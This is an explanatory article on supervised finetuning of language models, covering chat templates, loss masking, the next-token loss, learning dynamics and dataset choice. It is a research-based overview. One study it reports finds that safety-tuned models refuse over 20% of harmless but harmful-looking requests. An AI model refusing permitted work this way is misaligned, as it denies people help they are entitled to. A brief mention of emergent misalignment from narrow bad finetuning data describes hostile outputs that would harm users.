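# Supervised Finetuning of Language Models on Prompts and Sample Responses

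## What supervised finetuning is

Supervised finetuning trains a language model on examples of what it should write. Each example pairs a prompt, the text someone gives the model, with a sample response, the text the model should give back. Training makes the sample responses more probable. If it goes well, the model also responds in that manner to prompts outside the examples. Developers use the method to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, and to adapt an existing assistant to a particular job. Papers usually shorten the name to SFT. "Instruction tuning" is the same method applied to instructions and their answers.

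### Tokens and base models

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English words are one token each, but words in other languages break into smaller pieces. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. In Jurafsky and Martin's simplified example with only four candidates, the probabilities after "So long and thanks for" are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

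To produce text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer string. After "all", the token "the" has a probability of 0.77, so the probability of the continuation "all the" is 0.44 times 0.77, or about 0.34. Multiplying in the same way for each further token gives the probability of a whole paragraph. Supervised finetuning adjusts the probability of a complete sample response, given its prompt.

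A neural network computes the probabilities using its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has billions of these. In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next at each position. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Base models learn a great deal about the world because predicting text well takes more than grammar. For example, the right word after "The square root of 4 is" depends on arithmetic, and the right name after "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" depends on a fact about literature.

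It does not pick up a habit of answering. A base model continues text, and a continuation need not be an answer. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, reproduce a case from OpenAI's early work with its GPT models. The prompt was a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. The output was "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Nothing has gone wrong with the prediction here. A line like the prompt could easily stand in a list of similar lines, and then another such line is a likely thing to follow. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave much the same explanation: GPT-3 was guessing at a pattern, as if the prompt were text on "a random webpage". InstructGPT, the finetuned version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had just announced, did explain the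 landing. Its answer was that people went to the Moon, took pictures of what they saw and sent them back for everyone to look at. (OpenAI had put InstructGPT through reinforcement learning as well as supervised finetuning, so the contrast shows the effect of both.)

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, gives more examples. When a prompt in French asked for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories. It responded to a question about the purpose of a list in some computer code with four multiple-choice options and no answer. Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate this behavior, and they note that GPT-3 answered the code question about half the time. So the base model can often produce the answer, and the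 right format can make it do so. After "Q: Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:" the word "Charles" is a very probable next token, because the web is full of lists in which answers follow questions. Finetuning makes this kind of formatting unnecessary.

### Imitation, and where it comes in the order of training

Supervised finetuning trains a model to predict the next token, as pretraining does, but on text made up of prompts followed by good responses. Usually only the response tokens count toward the loss. The training is called "supervised" because every prompt comes with a given answer. For example, if a request to explain photosynthesis to a child is paired with a short, plain explanation, training raises the probability of that explanation after that request. Over thousands of such pairs, the model learns the general pattern of answering a request, which carries over to new requests.

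Supervised finetuning trains a model to imitate the sample responses fairly literally. The training doesn't indicate why a sample response is good, and it doesn't reward a different response that would have been just as good. The model is also trained to reproduce any errors and mannerisms in the sample responses as strongly as everything else in them.

The training distribution consists of the kinds of prompts and responses that the examples are drawn from. It might be English cooking questions with brief, polite answers, for example, or long software repair sessions. Finetuning directly trains the model's responses to prompts of these kinds, but the procedure alone does not determine how the model will respond to other prompts.

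Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages in making a language model. Pretraining produces the base model. Supervised finetuning then trains it to follow instructions. In the last stage, preference training, developers give the model pairs of responses in which someone has marked one as better, and train it towards the better one, often by reinforcement learning. Everything after pretraining is called post-training. According to Manning's *Instruction Fine-tuning*, the publisher's overview of a book chapter on the method, supervised finetuning comes before preference training because developers have little to collect preferences about until a model answers in a regular question-and-answer form.

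Reinforcement learning differs from supervised finetuning in that the model writes its own responses to a prompt. Something scores these attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score may come from a mechanical check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from a second model that predicts which response people would prefer. Mueller and Gao (2026), in *Post-training*, a lecture at Boston University, contrast learning from experience with copying training data. A sample response provides every token of a good answer, even one the model would never have found. A score is a single number for a whole attempt, and it helps little while all the attempts are bad. However, someone has to be able to write the sample response, whereas people can judge a result without knowing how to produce it, as Jurafsky and Martin point out. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement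 Learning* (2026), a survey of both methods, reports that recent research treats supervised finetuning as a special case of reinforcement learning, roughly one in which each sample response is an attempt given the highest score.

### From single tasks to written demonstrations

In 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues described the model now known as GPT-1 in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They pretrained it on more than 7,000 unpublished books and then finetuned it separately for each task on labelled examples. One task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The input was the two sentences with a dollar sign between them, and an extra output layer chose the label, so the finetuned model did not write a response. Three passes over the examples were enough for most tasks, and the method set new records on 9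 of the 12 it was tested on. On a dataset of only 2,490 examples, GPT-1 reached 56% accuracy, below the 61.7% of an older model trained on several tasks together. Radford and colleagues thought GPT-1 would probably benefit from such training too, but had not tried it.

Two groups tried it in 2021, and both phrased the tasks in ordinary language. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 existing datasets, wrote ten templates for each (for example, "Please translate this sentence to French"), and finetuned a model of 137 billion weights, which they called FLAN, on the result. To test whether it had learned anything general, they sorted the datasets into twelve types of task and left out every dataset of the type they meant to test. With no worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets from these unseen types.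 A version they finetuned without the instructions did substantially worse, so the instructions mattered as well as the practice on many tasks.

FLAN had limits that later papers tend not to mention. Finetuning improved on the base model on only three of the seven tasks that already amounted to finishing a sentence. It also made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at unseen tasks. Wei and colleagues suggested that the training tasks had used up the small models' capacity.

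That explanation may not apply to other models. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) trained a model called T0 with 11 billion weights, not many more than the 8 billion of the FLAN model that did poorly. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets at about a sixteenth of the size. It had a different architecture from FLAN and more varied prompts, from 36 contributors, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. Sanh and colleagues also explained their success more cautiously, claiming only that prompts are a format that works and taking no position on whether the model learns to understand them as instructions.

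FLAN and T0 drew on datasets that researchers had built for testing language software, while Ouyang and colleagues started from prompts that customers had typed. About 40 contractors wrote sample responses, called demonstrations, for a finetuning set of about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also had to write the earliest prompts, because people seldom sent plain instructions to a base model that did not follow them. After this supervised stage, contractors ranked several responses to the same prompt, and a second model learned to predict the rankings. Reinforcement learning then trained the finetuned model, using the second model's scores as the reward.

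One comparison in the paper isolates the effect of supervised finetuning. Ouyang and colleagues finetuned GPT-3 on the FLAN data and on the T0 data, with around a million examples each, and compared the results with GPT-3 finetuned on the 13,000 demonstrations. Judges preferred the FLAN version to the demonstration version only about 30% of the time, and the T0 version about 27%, although the demonstration set was more than seventy times smaller. This is largely because of the training distribution. Classification and question answering, the main tasks in the academic datasets, made up about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The demonstration version also benefited from test prompts that came from the same source as its training data. The result strongly supports matching the examples to the intended use, though it doesn't show that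 handwritten demonstrations are always better.

Supervised finetuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation (one is a quadrillion operations a second for a day), compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. In its announcement of InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI inferred from the small scale of its post-training that the procedure mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had and can add few new ones.

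### The method in 2026

Supervised finetuning is still the usual first step of post-training, though the datasets have grown and models now write many of the responses. Manning says around a million well-chosen prompts are enough for a good starting point, with diminishing returns after that. Some developers use far more. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, supervised finetuning is the first of eight post-training stages and uses 9.01 million samples, about 700 times the number of prompts in InstructGPT's set. The samples contain 44.5 billion tokens. Pretraining has grown too. According to Jurafsky and Martin, Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens, and 44.5 billion is about 0.3% of that. OpenAI's argument from proportions therefore still has some force, but a dataset of this size leaves far more room to teach something new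 than 13,000 demonstrations did.

The content has also widened. The finetuning data in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) cover mathematics, science, software engineering, role-playing and safety, among many other subjects. A sample response can also be a record of work in progress. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes how developers recorded whole coding sessions, including edits, calls to outside tools and test results, so that the model would learn to edit, run and test code instead of only producing a finished program.

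Developers differ somewhat on how supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning divide the work. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), supervised finetuning establishes the modes of response, and reinforcement learning brings the gains in mathematics and code. *Rufus-Air* gives the supervised stage a larger role, describing it as "not merely a warm-up" and crediting it with drawing out much of the model's capability and setting the floor for what follows. Both accounts leave further improvement to reinforcement learning, but they would lead a developer to spend money differently.

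Some models go through supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning more than once. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes the published training recipe for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model known for its long written-out reasoning. Its developers began with a small round of supervised finetuning on examples of such reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning. They then selected the best outputs of the resulting model, used them as sample responses for another round of supervised finetuning, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

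Supervised finetuning leaves two things to explain. The first is how some thousands of answered requests teach a model a pattern of response that it also applies to new requests. The second is why the examples can change behaviour that appears in none of them. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, yet the model could often follow instructions in French. This change was harmless, but finetuning on a narrow set of bad examples can also lead to hostile answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

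## How a prompt and a sample response change the model

Every training example goes through the same operations. Software joins the prompt and the response into one string of tokens and marks the tokens that will count toward a penalty. The model computes a probability for each marked token. The software turns these probabilities into the penalty, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. *Chat templates*, a documentation page from Hugging Face, which makes much of the open software for language models, has a short example. The prompt is "Which is bigger, a virus or a bacterium?" and the sample response is "A bacterium."

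### The chat template

A language model only continues a string of tokens, so the string has to show who is speaking. A chat template does this with fixed markers for where the system text, the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin and end. (System text is a standing direction, such as "Answer concisely", that comes before the conversation.) The template of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, formats the example as a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, an end token, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the answer, and a second end token.

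A base model has to learn what these markers mean during finetuning. Before that, according to Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the *RLHF Book*, it has learned only a few special tokens: one for the beginning of a text, one for the end, and one for padding, which makes all the examples in a batch the same length. After thousands of examples in which an answer follows the assistant marker, an answer becomes the probable continuation at that point, however the user words the request.

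Developers choose different markers, even for the same base model. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B both come from Mistral-7B, but Mistral-7B-Instruct's format puts each user message between a pair of instruction markers, while Zephyr-7B's labels every turn with its speaker. Hugging Face warns that these models would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers.

### The loss mask

The tokenizer then splits the string into tokens. For simplicity, suppose "bacterium" is one token. The response has four tokens: "A", "bacterium", the full stop and the end token.

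The model predicts the next token at every position in both the question and the answer, and the loss mask determines which predictions count toward the loss. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for a finetuning program, explains that the program uses the next token as the target for each position. Where a prediction should not count, the program changes the target to −100, which the loss calculation skips. The masked tokens stay in the input, so the model still uses the question to predict the answer but isn't trained to write the question.

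In a longer conversation, the mask usually hides every user turn and keeps every assistant turn as a training target. Sebastian Raschka points out in a technical note on prompt templates that when an agent calls outside tools, its request to a tool can be a training target, while the tool's result is usually only context. He also warns against finding the boundaries by searching the text for words such as "assistant", since a user may type the same word.

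Two people could train on the same conversations with the same software and teach the model different things, because the software's default behavior depends on how the dataset is stored. If a dataset stores prompts and responses separately, Hugging Face's program counts only the response tokens in the loss. If it stores whole conversations as lists of messages, the program also counts the user turns unless the developer switches on a setting to exclude them.

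### The loss

The penalty, or loss, for one example is

loss = −Σ log p(response token | prompt and earlier response tokens)

where the sum runs over the response tokens that the mask leaves in, and log is the natural logarithm. A token with a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.61.

Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 0.15, then "bacterium" 0.60, the full stop 0.90 and the end token 0.80. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 1.90, 0.51, 0.11 and 0.22, and their sum, 2.74, is the loss. The probability of the complete response is the product of the four probabilities, 0.0648, and its negative logarithm is also 2.74. Lowering the loss is therefore the same as raising the probability of the whole sample response. Programs usually report the average loss per counted token, which here is 0.68.

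Most of this loss comes from the word "A". The word "bacterium", which contains the biological fact, adds about a quarter as much. Any probability the model gives to an equally good answer, such as "The bacterium is bigger", does not reduce the loss, so the choice of phrasing can easily affect the update more than the fact the example was supposed to teach.

### Why training supplies the true earlier tokens

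The 0.60 for "bacterium" is its probability given that the response began with "A", which the model would seldom have written itself. During training, the program feeds the model the earlier tokens of the sample response, regardless of what the model would have produced. This is called teacher forcing.

One reason to have the model predict each token from the sample response's earlier tokens, rather than from its own output, is speed. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes the usual implementation, which feeds in the whole string at once and uses a "causal mask" to block each position from using later tokens. (This mask is separate from the loss mask.) The model can then compute its predictions for all the response tokens in a single pass, whereas writing a response of 500 tokens takes 500 passes, one after another.

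The other reason to feed in the true tokens is that the targets would otherwise stop making sense. If the model began its answer with "In terms of size", the sample response's second token, "bacterium", would still be the second target, and training towards it would teach the model to write nonsense.

The drawback appears later, when the model generates text on its own. In the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, which extends the earlier paper, Ren (2025) notes that the model predicts from the dataset's tokens in training but from its own tokens in use. Suppose a finetuned model gets a digit wrong in the second line of a long calculation. If the sample responses contained no wrong digits, they also contained no examples of noticing and correcting one. The most probable continuation may then be a neat calculation that carries the wrong digit to the end.

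Small risks also add up. A model with a 1% chance of such a slip at each token has only about a 13% chance of writing 200 tokens without one. This estimate is pessimistic, because many slips are harmless and pretraining includes plenty of text in which people correct themselves. Still, the loss on the sample responses measures how well the model continues a good beginning written by someone else, not what it does after a beginning of its own. Reinforcement learning avoids this gap because it trains on responses the model has written.

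### One step on one token

The first response token illustrates how the loss changes the model. The model gives each candidate token a score, which can be any number. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to one. A real vocabulary has many thousands of candidates, but this example has four: "The" with a probability of 0.50, "In" with 0.30, "A" with 0.15 and "Well" with 0.05. The sample response starts with "A", so the loss for this token is −log 0.15, or about 1.90.

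The gradient lists how fast the loss would rise if each score alone went up. For this loss, it equals the model's probabilities minus the target, which is 1 for the token in the sample response and 0 for every other token. Ren and Sutherland derive this in full.

(0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05) − (0, 0, 1, 0) = (0.50, 0.30, −0.85, 0.05)

Training moves against the gradient, so a step of size 1 on the scores lowers the score of "The" by 0.50, "In" by 0.30 and "Well" by 0.05, and raises the score of "A" by 0.85. Running softmax again gives "A" a probability of about 0.38 and "The" about 0.33, and the loss falls from 1.90 to 0.97. "Well" becomes slightly more probable even though its score fell, because the scores of "The" and "In" fell further.

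A second step with the same step size raises the probability of "A" from 0.38 to about 0.60. This update is smaller than the first because the gradient on "A" has shrunk from −0.85 to −0.62. As the probability approaches 1, the gradient approaches zero and the example stops changing the model. Tokens the model predicts poorly therefore affect training much more than tokens it already predicts well.

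Training changes the scores by changing the weights that produce them. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards through the network's layers to calculate a gradient for each weight. Each weight is then changed by its gradient multiplied by a small number called the learning rate. One update normally covers all the response tokens of several examples. Some methods alter the loss or train only a small set of added weights, but they also use prediction errors to change weights.

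### Why other prompts move

The model uses the same weights to answer the prompt about bacteria and every other prompt, so changing them for one prompt will almost certainly change its responses to others. A linear model is the simplest case for showing how large those changes are.

Suppose a list of numbers *x*, the feature vector, describes the prompt, and that this vector has length 1. The scores are *W* times *x*, where *W* is a table of weights with one row for each candidate token. The gradient on *W* is then the error from the last section, (0.50, 0.30, −0.85, 0.05), times *x*. A training step of size 1 subtracts this from *W*. For another prompt with feature vector *x′*, the scores change by

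−(0.50, 0.30, −0.85, 0.05) × (*x* · *x′*)

The last factor is the overlap of the two feature vectors, which is found by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. The overlap is 1 if the vectors are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. On the trained prompt the overlap is 1, so the scores change by the step worked out above. If the other prompts start from the same four probabilities, the results are as follows.

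| First token | Before the step | Trained prompt | Prompt with overlap 0.6 | Prompt with overlap 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| "In" | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| "A" | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| "Well" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Whether this is good or bad depends on the other prompt. If it is "Which is heavier, a brick or a feather?", the model has usefully learned a way of answering that also fits a question it never trained on. If it is "Which is bigger, the moon or the sun?", Hugging Face's documentation gives the sample response "The sun.", but the same step has lowered the probability of "The" from 0.50 to 0.40. If only the virus question is in the training set, no other example corrects this. If both examples are in the set, each partly undoes the other's effect, and repeated steps have to use the features on which the two prompts differ.

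An overlap can also be negative, in which case training on one prompt makes the response less probable on the other. At −0.6, for example, the probability of "A" falls from 0.15 to about 0.08. The arithmetic is the same for useful generalisation and unwanted side effects, regardless of what the developer intended.

### The general form

A real network has no fixed feature vectors, because training also changes the layers that compute the features. Ren and Sutherland, two researchers at the University of British Columbia, worked out what takes the place of the overlap. For one small step of gradient descent on one example,

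change in log probabilities on another prompt ≈ −η × A × K × G

Here η is the step size, A is the response of the other prompt to a change in its scores, K is the gradient similarity between the two prompts, and G is the error on the trained example.

G is the predicted probabilities minus the target, and it sets the direction and strength of the push. An example that the model already predicts well has a small G, so training on it has little effect on the model's predictions for any prompt.

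K, called the empirical neural tangent kernel, replaces the overlap. For each prompt and each candidate token, there is a list of how much every weight in the network affects that token's score. Each entry of K is computed by taking one list from each of the two prompts, multiplying them weight by weight, and adding up the products. If the same weights raise the same scores on both prompts, the corresponding entries of K are large, and a change made for one prompt carries over to the other. If the two prompts depend on different weights, or if the effects cancel out, the entries are near zero. In the linear model, K reduces to the overlap, which is the same for each token, with no mixing between tokens. In a real network, K has an entry for every pair of tokens, so raising the score of "A" on one prompt could also raise the score of "The" on another.

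A describes how a change in the other prompt's scores affects its probabilities. Only differences between scores matter after softmax, so A subtracts the average change in the scores, weighted by the probabilities the model already has. For example, on a prompt with an overlap of 0.6, the model might already give the token "A" a probability of 0.97 and the other three tokens 0.01 each. The training step changes the scores exactly as much as before, but the probability of "A" only rises to 0.98. The same change in scores has a visible effect when the model is undecided, but almost none when it is already sure of that token.

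For a response of many tokens, Ren and Sutherland add up the contributions of all the trained tokens. The similarity then depends on both the prompt and the response so far, so the formula can also help explain how training on one response to a prompt changes the probability of a different response to the same prompt.

### What the experiments found

Ren and Sutherland first tried the idea on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. One update on an image of a 4 made the label "4" more probable for other 4s. It also made "4" more probable for an image of a 9, which looks similar, and had almost no effect on an image of a 0. Over many updates these small effects accumulated, and the network gave 4s a noticeable probability of being 9s. Ren adds that the pattern gradually vanishes as training converges.

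They then finetuned language models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion weights on 5,000 examples from public datasets. Each prompt in these datasets has a preferred and a rejected response, and the supervised finetuning used only the preferred one. Every 25 updates, they measured the probability the model assigned to 14 kinds of response to 500 of the training prompts. These included the preferred response, rephrasings of it, the rejected response, responses to other questions, random English sentences, and words in scrambled order.

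The trained response became more probable throughout training, as expected, with its log probability rising from about −130 to −90 over eight passes through the data. Rephrasings of the trained response, the rejected response and even unrelated English sentences first became slightly more probable and then less probable, although the model never trained on any of them. The scrambled words became less probable from the start.

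The formula accounts for this with two opposing effects. Training on one response raises the probability of similar responses, in proportion to the remaining error. But the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to one, so raising the probability of the trained response also lowers the others. Early in training the error is large and the first effect is stronger. As the error shrinks, the first effect fades and the second remains. Scrambled words share so little with the trained response that only the second effect applies to them.

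A variation of the experiment supports this explanation. When Ren and Sutherland finetuned on the preferred responses, as is usual, rephrasings of those responses lost probability more slowly than the model's own original answer, but rephrasings of the rejected responses did not. When they trained on the rejected responses instead, rephrasings of the rejected responses declined more slowly, and rephrasings of the preferred responses no longer did. The slower decline therefore depended on which responses the model was trained on, and cannot have come just from the preferred responses being better text.

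One kind of response kept gaining probability throughout training, even though it answered the wrong question. This was the sample response to a different question in the training set, and its probability rose because the model was also training on it directly. Ren and Sutherland propose this as an explanation for some hallucinations, in which a finetuned model answers question A with phrases or facts from the answer to question B. The mechanism is plausible, though they call it hypothetical. They measured the probability of whole responses, and a model will practically never write out in full a response with a log probability near −100. These measurements do not show whether the same drift puts single wrong facts into real answers.

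### The similarity is the model's own

For digits, K more or less matches a person's sense of which prompts are alike, but Ren and Sutherland's results suggest that it need not for language. When they trained on ChatGPT's rephrasing of a response, the likelihood of other text written by ChatGPT rose more than that of the original response. The model treated texts by the same writer as similar even where their meanings were far apart. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the idioms a language model uses most help identify its writing, like a fingerprint.

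They also compared rephrasings that kept a response's format but changed its meaning with ones that kept the meaning but changed the words. The first kind usually had the higher probability, which they take as a sign that finetuning may be more sensitive to format than to content. This evidence is weaker, since a rephrasing can have a high probability without having gained much from training.

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) finetuned three models of 1.5 to 8 billion weights on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful requests. But the models also refused more than 20% of harmless requests that looked harmful, such as "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program.

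To find out why, Lu and colleagues estimated the gradient similarity among 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts that looked harmful, and 25 ordinary ones. Computing K exactly is infeasible for a model of this size, so they approximated it, and only for the first token of the response, where a refusal usually begins. The similarity between the harmful prompts and those that only looked harmful was high and changed little during training. The model's responses to both depended on much the same weights, so learning to refuse a harmful prompt also raised the probability of refusing one that only looked harmful.

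If similarity is the cause, reducing it should reduce the false refusals. Lu and colleagues tested this by adding a stage before finetuning to push the model's internal representations of the two kinds of prompt apart. After this stage, training on refusals spread much less to harmless requests, and the model kept most of the safety benefit. This is better evidence than the correlation alone because reducing the similarity also reduced the spread. The result on one of their five test sets deserves less weight, since that set also supplied the harmless-looking prompts for the extra stage.

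A developer can judge what the training examples mean by reading them, but can't tell which other prompts the model will answer differently after training on them. Two prompts can also be similar because the model adopts the same persona, or character, in answering them, even if they share no words or topic.

### Where the approximation stops holding

The formula treats the network as linear near its current weights, and its error grows with the square of the step size. In the four-token example, with a step of 0.1, the formula predicts that "A" will rise from 0.15 to 0.1669, and the true value is 0.1667. With a step of 1, it predicts 0.44, and the true value is 0.38. Finetuning uses small steps, so the formula should be close for a single update.

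Over a whole training run, A, K and G all change as the weights move. G shrinks predictably as the model learns the examples, but changes in K are harder to predict. Ren and Sutherland assume only that the *relative* influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable, not that K stays constant. For the digit network, they computed K directly and found that, after a messy early phase, the ranking of which digits influence which held up well even while the size of K changed a lot. The computation was too large for language models, so they calculated a lower bound from the observed changes in probability. This bound was also fairly steady. Its steadiness gives the assumption some support, but it isn't an independent check, because K is supposed to explain those same changes.

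The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, in which each step depends only on the current examples. Most finetuning uses methods such as Adam, which also carry over momentum from earlier steps and rescale the step for each weight. Ren acknowledges that the analysis has no equivalent of momentum, and that higher-order effects can matter over a long training run. The thesis reports language-model experiments only for models of up to 3 billion weights. Nothing suggests that the basic mechanism is different in larger models, but the patterns of rise and fall might differ.

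The approximation is more likely to hold when finetuning keeps the weights close to their pretrained values. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for methods that train only a small number of weights, explicitly penalising distance from the pretrained weights makes training equivalent to learning with a kernel of this kind. There is no such guarantee for a long run that changes the weights a lot. It seems safest to use the formula to explain why a change spreads and which prompts it is likely to reach first, and to measure the final probabilities instead of calculating them.

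### Faults in the template, the mask and the end token

All of this assumes that the program trains on the string the developer intended. Often it doesn't. These faults are hard to notice because the training loss can look normal, but they usually show in the model's output.

If the template used with the finetuned model differs from the one used in training, every prompt falls outside the training distribution. The model may still handle easy questions, so the fault is easy to miss. Raschka lists symptoms that appear on harder questions, such as echoing the user, ignoring the system text, printing role markers in the answer and writing both sides of the conversation. If the assistant marker is missing, the prompt ends inside or just after the user's message, and the model may extend that message instead of replying to it. Training examples already contain the assistant's turn, so the program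 should not add another assistant marker after it.

Smaller errors in the template are harder to see. Many templates insert beginning and end tokens, and a tokenizer that runs afterwards may insert them again. The result looks almost right when printed as text, but the duplicates can make the model perform worse or, in Raschka's experience, give an empty answer. A stray space or line break can also change the tokens, which usually causes a slight but repeatable loss of quality.

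If the loss mask leaves in the user's turns, part of each update trains the model to write questions as users do. If the mask hides part of the response, the model doesn't learn to predict the hidden tokens. In the bacterium example, wrongly hiding the first response token, "A", would remove its loss of 1.90, which was most of the loss. If the mask hides the whole response, the model learns nothing from the example. Raschka warns that a batch with no valid targets can also make the average loss undefined in some programs, because computing it means dividing by zero.

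The easiest fault to recognise is a missing end token. The model learns to stop by predicting this token, and it can't learn to do so if the token never counts towards the loss. Many programs cause this problem by using the end token for padding as well and then masking out all the padding, which masks the real end token too. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a detailed reconstruction of OpenAI's early work on summaries, reports that a model trained this way often carries on writing after it finishes its summary. Using a separate padding token fixes the problem.

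*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) measures the harm done by a training recipe that included the end token in the text but masked its loss. The developers restored the loss on this token and changed nothing else. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the share of outputs that began with the correct answer was 69.25% before the change and 69.31% after it, so the model was no better at reasoning. But before the change, the model had often kept writing after a correct answer, and the automatic scorer had marked those outputs wrong, so the score understated the model's reasoning ability.

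A related fault is training with one end token while the program that runs the model waits for another. Some base models, including several in the Qwen family, already come with a chat template, and Hugging Face's manual tells developers to set the end token to match the template so that responses stop properly. Even a correctly placed end token can cause problems if the sample responses are an unsuitable length. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a paper on image captions, describes translation systems that gave the end token too much probability and stopped early, and captioning models that had trained on long captions and kept going after they had covered everything in the picture.

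Most of these faults take a few minutes to find before training and can waste a whole run if they go unnoticed. Raschka recommends printing one batch that shows, side by side, each position, its input token, its target, and whether it counts toward the loss. The first and last response tokens and the end token should count, while the user's text and the padding should not. After that, it helps to have the model answer a few new prompts and to look at the raw tokens before other software trims them, since trimming can hide faults.

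## Choosing the prompts and sample responses

A correct template and mask make sure that the model trains on the intended text, but the developer still has to decide which prompts to include, how many to use, how varied they should be, and whether people, a stronger model or the model itself should write the responses. Much of the advice on these choices depends on what one thinks finetuning does. A small, clean dataset should be enough if finetuning only brings out abilities the base model already has, but if it teaches new ones, the dataset has to include examples of them.

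### The case for a thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) finetuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in all. They took 400 examples from the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an academic collection of tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They varied the prompts as much as they could but kept the responses in the single style of a helpful assistant.

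People judged LIMA's responses to 300 test prompts to be as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time. They also tended to prefer LIMA's responses to those of the same base model finetuned on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that finetuning teaches it which formats to use when responding to users.

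They also varied the data for a smaller model and had ChatGPT grade its responses from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point. Stack Exchange questions worked better than the same number of wikiHow articles, whose prompts all ask how to do something, though the two sites differ in other ways too. Increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples up to sixteenfold made no difference.

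Adding a few examples of a missing kind mattered much more. LIMA's training data had no conversations longer than one exchange, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in longer conversations. Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations and trained again from the base model. The new version failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty examples can hardly teach a model to converse from scratch, so this is some of the best evidence for the hypothesis. The 13 refusals in the training set had less effect, since LIMA still gave unsafe responses to 4 of 10 prompts with malicious intent.

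### Style and the judges

Most of this evidence comes from people or models comparing responses, and a confident style can sway their judgments. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, finetuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, much of it from conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's responses as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the finetuned models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. One finetuned model answered a technical question in the same format as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the content of its answer was completely wrong.

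More of this broad imitation data didn't help, but a larger base model did. Gudibande and colleagues also finetuned on a narrow dataset of 6,000 questions and answers that resembled one factual test, and accuracy on that test rose quickly towards ChatGPT's.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) finds the same problem in LIMA's evaluation method. It compares a model finetuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with one finetuned on 1,000 school maths problems. When GPT-4o judged their answers to maths questions using LIMA's judging prompt, it preferred those of the LIMA-trained model, even though many were wrong. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues found in *Long Is More for Alignment* that model judges preferred models trained on the 1,000 longest responses in a standard dataset over models trained on carefully curated sets such as LIMA's. They suggest that long responses contain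 more to learn from, though the judges may also favour longer answers.

LIMA is therefore good evidence that 1,000 examples can teach a style of response, but weaker evidence that there is little else to teach.

### How many examples, and of what kinds

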